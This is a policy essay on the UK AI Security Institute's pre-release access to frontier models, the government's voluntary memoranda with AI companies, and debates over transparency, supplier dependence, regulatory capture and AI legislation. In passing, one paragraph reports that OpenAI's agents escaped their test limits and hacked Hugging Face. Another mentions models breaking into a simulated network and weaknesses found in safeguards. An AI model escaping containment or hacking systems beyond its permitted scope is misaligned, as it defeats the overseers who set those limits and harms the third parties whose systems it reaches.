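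Anthropic had reason to be careful about foreign access. In June the US government had temporarily banned foreign users from two earlier Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). American officials had worried that users could get around the models' safeguards. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the decision on Mythos 5.1 raised fears in Britain that Washington alone would review frontier models.

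On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the administration wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

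The policy may not have been very consistent. Jones reported that AISI had tested OpenAI's Astra at the start of September, the same week OpenAI released it. US agencies may have finished with Astra by then, or the White House may have been stricter with Anthropic.

It is also unclear which later models the request affected. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days before Politico's report. AISI may have been unable to test these models before release, though it could presumably still use them afterwards as a customer.

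Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model. The reports disagree on how much choice Anthropic had. Stan wrote that the White House "asked", while Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that it had "ordered" companies to stop sharing and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Kelly, following the Financial Times, wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. Anthropic had recently faced an export ban, so it may have seen little difference between a request and an order.

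The Telegraph reported on 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, that the Trump administration had reversed its position. Narayan had lobbied for the change. American developers could now give AISI early access to their models without getting into trouble with their own government, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The reversal did not require them to do so.

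Narayan confirmed on 12 October that pre-release testing would continue. He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but when Bloomberg pressed him on whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). His caution seems right, since the White House could make the same request about the next model.

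It is unclear whether the request affected Google DeepMind. Politico and Bloomberg named only OpenAI and Anthropic, but Butcher, citing the Telegraph, included Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models AISI could see again. No report identifies a Google model that AISI did not receive. Google DeepMind's London headquarters might not have exempted it, because its parent company is American and has agreed to pre-release reviews by the US government.

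The evidence that access resumed is strongest for OpenAI. AISI's report of 1 December shows that it had received GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off, which required OpenAI's cooperation. The report does not say whether AISI received the model before its release. AISI said it expected to test other companies' frontier models in future.

The government has given only a general assurance about Anthropic. An MP had asked the Foreign Office about the company's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. The minister replied on 3 December, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), that AISI has good relations with the leading developers, including Anthropic, and still tests the most capable models before they are deployed. He did not name any model, so it remains unconfirmed whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1 or has tested a later Anthropic model before release.

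Anthropic did not breach its memorandum, in which it said it would continue a research collaboration but did not promise AISI a model. If Google DeepMind had withheld a frontier model in the same way, that would have been hard to reconcile with the "priority technical access" in its memorandum, although AISI would still have had no legal remedy.

A firmer clause might not have helped. The memoranda depend on the goodwill of the company and the British government, but it was American officials who asked companies to keep their models from AISI. They did so even though the US government had signed its own memorandum with Britain, the Tech Prosperity Deal, which covers the two countries' testing bodies. The White House's text of the deal, *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*, has aims that include best practice in measurement and standards, a better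 understanding of advanced models, and exchanges of staff.

### Voluntary access or a legal duty

Voluntary access has been quick to set up. AISI was working with Google DeepMind on testing in the month it was founded, whereas a bill would first have had to define a frontier model, go through consultation and pass through Parliament. The arrangement can also keep pace with the technology, because when AISI wants a new kind of test, it can ask for what it needs without waiting for new regulations.

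Supporters also argue that companies are more open with a partner than with a regulator. An engineer who suspects a weakness in a safeguard may readily tell an AISI researcher who can help fix it. If the same disclosure could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would want to see it first. Clifford had this in mind when he urged ministers to preserve AISI's collaboration with the companies under any regulation. The worry that regulation would reduce openness is reasonable but easy to overstate, since bank supervisors can demand confidential information by law and banks still talk to them informally.

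The argument that voluntary cooperation allows deeper technical testing is stronger. Parliament could require a company to hand over a model, but a test like Zero Energy also needs a version with the right safeguards disabled and engineers who will answer questions when something fails. A company that resented the duty could comply slowly and give little help. A law could require some of this help, but officials would struggle to list in advance everything a good test needs.

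One argument for a legal duty to provide access is that companies can withdraw voluntary access at any time. A developer that is in a hurry to launch, or that has a worrying model, has more reason than usual to avoid outside testing. Voluntary access also puts companies that cooperate at a disadvantage, because rivals that skip testing can launch sooner. A legal duty would apply to every developer on the same terms, including those that have never signed a memorandum.

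However, while Parliament can pass a law about conduct abroad, British regulators cannot easily enforce it against a developer whose staff, computers and models are in the United States. They can more easily control sales in Britain. A law might, for example, forbid a developer to sell a frontier model to British customers until AISI had held it for 30 days.

Such a law would probably have worked for GPT-6 Sol in ordinary circumstances, because OpenAI wants British customers and 30 days is a tolerable delay. If the White House had asked OpenAI to hold the model back, the company would have had to postpone its British launch until US agencies were finished. AISI would then have tested the model before British customers got it, but possibly weeks after Americans had started using it. The law would have done nothing about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations at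 launch, even though a powerful hacking model can threaten British networks wherever its users are.

A duty would therefore help most against a reluctant company and much less when a foreign government forbids sharing. In that case, ministers need an agreement with Washington, perhaps one that guarantees AISI a model within a fixed number of days after US agencies receive it. Narayan's lobbying secured a reversal, but public accounts of it mention no such guarantee. The two approaches could work together, because a British duty would give a company a commercial reason to press American officials for a quick review.

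Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could give AISI the power to compel access, but they put more weight on making the institute less dependent on early access. They suggest that AISI develop Inspect, its free testing software, into an industry standard and help set requirements for British firms that test AI systems. They also want it to do more research on how to verify AI systems and trace what AI agents do. AISI could do much of this with models already on sale, but this work would not show ministers what an unreleased model can do.

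## Transparency, dependence and regulatory capture

Critics object that the memoranda escape scrutiny, make the state dependent on its suppliers, and let the industry shape the rules it will have to follow. These objections need separate answers, although people often treat them as one. For instance, a department could publish everything about a partnership and still become dependent on the company.

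### Transparency

The complaint about scrutiny is that the memoranda give outsiders almost nothing to measure and that partnerships of this kind fall outside the procurement rules. The first claim is true, since the texts contain no targets, budgets or duty to report. The second is true until a department buys something, when officials normally have to advertise the contract and defend their choice. They usually don't have to justify themselves publicly in this way when they accept a free pilot, borrow a company's engineers or ask its staff what a policy should contain. Much of what the memoranda propose happens at this stage, before any purchase.

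In the government's defence, DSIT published all four memoranda, and each leaves later procurement decisions open. The OpenAI memorandum is short, and readers can easily see how little it commits either side to. Freedom of information law also applies, and Valliance used it to establish that DSIT had run no trials under that memorandum.

These replies deal well with the suspicion of a secret contract but less well with what happened after signing. Anyone making a freedom of information request has to know which public body to ask and roughly what to ask for, but the contracts register names only a reseller for what was probably the Ministry of Justice's ChatGPT purchase.

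The government's progress update of January 2026 left out the memoranda, although ministers had made ambitious claims for them. *UK Government partners with OpenAI to revamp public services* (Villegas, 2025) quotes Kyle as saying that the OpenAI partnership would create high-paid jobs, drive investment in infrastructure and give the country "agency over how this world-changing technology moves forward". A government that expects results on that scale should be able to list some of them later. Ministers could also argue that an agreement without obligations leaves nothing to audit, but their earlier claims make this less persuasive.

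DSIT could have met most of the objection by publishing a page a year listing the pilots it had started, the free services it had accepted and their rough value, and the company staff working in departments. None of this would expose a trade secret. AISI is a harder case, because details of a weakness in a model could help attackers, but it could still publish which companies had given it a model before release. The public learned from the press that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1.

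Secrecy, or the appearance of it, also reduces public trust. In a poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, 84% of respondents worried that the government puts the sector's interests first. The poll cannot show whether the worry is justified, since few respondents will have followed what ministers and companies discuss. But it suggests that ministers who publish little and rely on public goodwill don't have much of it to begin with.

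### Dependence on a supplier

Lock-in can begin well before a tender. Suppose a department tries Company A's assistant free for a year. Its staff learn how to get good answers from it, its engineers connect it to the case files, and its security team approves it. The department then holds an open competition, in which A bids £5 million and Company B bids £4.5 million. Moving to B would cost another £1 million in retraining, new connections and security checks. If officials count that cost, as they reasonably might, A wins within the rules despite its higher bid.

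The pilot may also affect what the department asks for. Officials who have used A's product for a year will tend to describe their needs in terms of what it does well. A company's engineers can unintentionally have the same effect, because they are the people in the room who know what is possible. The Google DeepMind memorandum denies the company any advantage in later competitions, but staff will still remember what they have learned.

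Campaigners made a related complaint in July 2025, when they called a deal for Google to provide free technology to the public sector "dangerously naïve", according to Villegas. Ministers did not announce the OpenAI memorandum until later that month, but the worry about free help also applies to it.

None of the memoranda is exclusive. The government uses Claude for GOV.UK Chat and OpenAI's models for Humphrey and Consult, and GDS built its system so that it could change models. Switching is probably manageable for a tool that answers questions from published guidance, because GDS can put the same questions to another model and compare the answers.

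The planned assistant for jobseekers looks more exposed to lock-in, because a replacement would have to inherit its memory of earlier conversations and behave acceptably in situations that are hard to test. Civil servants are eventually meant to maintain it without Anthropic's engineers, which is the right precaution, but they may still be unable to run it on another company's model. The government could check this easily by requiring a working demonstration on a rival model before the pilot expands.

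### Sovereign capability

Having several suppliers protects the government if one company raises its prices or goes out of business, but much less if the suppliers are subject to the same foreign government. Three of the four memoranda are with American companies, counting Google LLC, the named party to the Google DeepMind text. In June 2026 the US government temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models. A wider order of that kind could cut off Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini together, leaving only Cohere, which is Canadian.

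A simple test of sovereign capability is whether a service would still work if a foreign company or government withdrew its consent. The memoranda do little to help Britain pass this test, because they neither transfer a model nor guarantee continued service. Storing data in Britain protects the files but does not protect the ability to process them. Even Stargate UK, which OpenAI paused, would have run OpenAI's models on Nvidia chips.

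Clifford's Action Plan had the bolder aim of giving Britain national champions in AI, companies with a stake in the most advanced systems. Agreements with established foreign companies do not directly serve that aim, though they might indirectly if British researchers gain skills from the partnership or British start-ups build products on the models. But the agreements also help those foreign companies get to know the customers that a British competitor would need.

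Ministers can answer that they fund British companies separately, chiefly through the Sovereign AI Unit and its budget of up to £500 million. That is a fair reply, because the memoranda need not serve every purpose. *Who owns the future?* (Darling, 2026) weakens it a little by reporting, from freedom of information disclosures, that over a third of the businesses in the government's main AI fund have American owners, though most do not. Investing in an American-owned business can still benefit Britain, because the staff and tax receipts may stay there, but someone abroad could decide to move or close the business.

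On 16 June 2026, MPs voted 255 to 77 against an amendment that would have required the government to publish a Digital Sovereignty Strategy covering foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology in important networks (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). Governments routinely vote down amendments they did not write, so the result is weak evidence of what MPs think of the idea.

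The best defence of the memoranda is that Britain would depend on foreign models even without them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, observes that the country has no domestic developer of general-purpose models and relies on American and Chinese ones. Refusing to sign with OpenAI would not have produced a British alternative. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could partly reduce this dependence. Nobody can withdraw a copy that is already on a British server, but it would become outdated, and the government would still rely on a foreign developer for its successor. A department could keep an open-weight model as a fallback for essential services. It might perform less well, but it would keep working during a dispute with the US government.

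Dependence also gives Washington something to bargain with. American companies promised £31 billion of investment alongside the Tech Prosperity Deal, but Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, reports that they have since abandoned some of those pledges. Talks on the deal have restarted but remain stuck on Britain's online safety rules and its 2% tax on the revenues of large digital companies. Kirkwood asks whether ministers will give up regulatory powers in return for closer ties. The memoranda are not part of those talks, but ministers will find it harder to refuse American demands as public services rely more on American models.

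### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence causes policy to serve the industry at the public's expense. Lobbying can occur without capture, because it may fail or may persuade ministers of something true. Cooperation can be entirely in the public interest, as when OpenAI disables a model's safeguards so that AISI can test it. To show capture, a critic has to show that the public lost out because of the industry's influence.

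A company can gain this kind of influence without bribery or bad faith. Officials may rely on it for information they cannot get elsewhere, and so come to see a problem as the company does. They may also hope to work there one day. A company that regularly meets ministers can also affect which problems they discuss. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* describes another route, in which regulators who depend on OpenAI's tools become more inclined to favour it in policy decisions.

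Applied to the memoranda, the argument is that the agreements give companies privileged access, which changes policy in ways that harm the public.

There is some evidence that large technology companies have access to ministers. Critics accused Starmer's government of giving priority to these companies' views when it consulted on policy, and Kirkwood links the charge to a Guardian report of May 2025 on an analysis of ministers' meetings. Only Anthropic had signed a memorandum by then, so if ministers were already too close to the industry, the later memoranda look more like a result of that closeness than its cause. To show that a memorandum increased access, one would have to compare the change in a company's number of meetings after signing with the change for a similar company that never signed. Even that would miss a lot, because the published records describe meetings in a few words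 and leave out most officials.

#### The Clifford appointment

Clifford's career gives critics a more vivid example of closeness between government and AI companies. He had advised the prime minister on AI and written the Action Plan, and he was the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. On 2 September 2026 his appointment as Anthropic's managing director of international affairs became public. The job covers the company's dealings with governments outside North America, according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), and he planned to remain ARIA's chair.

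Two days later, Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, objected in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She called the Anthropic job a "global lobbying role" and said that holding both posts "creates a clear conflict of interest", since much of ARIA's research involves AI. She asked what assessment officials had made, and what would stop commercially valuable information from passing to Anthropic.

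McDonald, the science minister, replied on 18 September that officials had known of Clifford's plans since 31 July. They had judged the conflict manageable and in August had agreed safeguards with the department's interim permanent secretary, its most senior official. Clifford was to stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and could not use ARIA's information to help it. He had resigned by the time McDonald wrote. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports him saying that he did not want the new job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work". Stan notes that the Guardian described him as forced out under pressure from senior MPs. Onwurah said that questions remained.

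McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November while the department looked for a successor, but on tighter terms. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic in that time and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also asked officials to look at strengthening the department's handling of conflicts of interest. He said he was confident in the new safeguards, but it is hard to see why a two-month handover needed more protection than the open-ended arrangement his officials had accepted in August.

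Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI strategy*, complained that British start-ups would now be competing against the well-connected lobbyist who was meant to be their champion. The worry is reasonable, because Clifford knows how the government works and whom to call. His move is much weaker evidence of past influence. The Action Plan appeared some twenty months before he took the job, and nothing public shows that he wrote it with Anthropic in mind or influenced the company's memorandum. The episode does show that officials were prepared to tolerate a serious conflict of interest, and that the arrangement ended after less than a week of public attention.

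#### Whether access has changed policy

At first sight, the history of legislation fits the capture argument quite well. In January 2025 ministers intended to put AISI on a statutory footing and to consult on a law for the most powerful models. They then signed four memoranda, and by December 2026 no such law had followed. At Labour's conference in the autumn, Narayan said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he thought copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese consulted, said this was an overstatement, because a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners but does not face a ban.

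Pressure for a law came from Parliament. In the letter, Onwurah had also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of powers to obtain models, require incident reports and halt releases. The committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, praised AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

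On 30 November Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Less than a week later Reynolds, the business secretary, ruled out a domestic law, saying it was "not as easy" as passing one and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. His main fear was that Britain might lose access to frontier models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026). Officials had a similar fear about AISI's early access. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

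If Reynolds's argument is right, companies can influence policy without lobbying him, because ministers may hold back for fear that a developer will keep its models away. Whether this counts as capture depends on how real the danger is, since a minister acting purely in the public interest would also want to keep useful models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The EU has a general AI law and Britain does not, so the gap of four percentage points may mean that regulation reduces access, but not by much. However, the figures cover releases to customers, and AISI's access before release may be more fragile. The White House interrupted that access in September, which suggests that some of the influence belongs to Washington rather than the companies.

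Other evidence points away from capture. In September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and to prevent repeats. Smith thought it went much further, allowing ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. A developer might be subject to these powers because, for example, an energy company relied on its model.

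A government that simply did what AI companies wanted would be unlikely to ask for such powers. Smith complained that it had asked too quietly, and that Parliament would probably have only one real chance to examine the clause, on 26 October. The details are to follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry. The consultation will be a better test of capture than the amendment, because companies would gain most from influence at that stage and outsiders would find it hardest to see.

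AISI's publications are another test of its independence, because a captured institute would presumably avoid embarrassing its partners. AISI has reported that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network, in five hours by Constantin's account, and it has found many weaknesses in companies' safeguards. These findings are evidence of independence, but the companies may not have minded them much. A company can treat a striking result about hacking as proof that its model is powerful, and it usually wants to hear about weaknesses it can fix. A report that a company had released a model against AISI's advice would be much stronger evidence.

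The committee's list of ten gaps is a plausible account of what the public lacks, and if one of them led to a serious accident, the absence of a law would look harmful. But critics would still have to show that a law would have prevented the accident, and that ministers held back because of the companies' access to them. Ministers may instead have feared American tariffs, hoped for economic growth or sincerely doubted that a British law could work. Distinguishing between these explanations would require internal records, such as the advice ministers received when they dropped the plans of January 2025 and any company submissions that the advice relied on.
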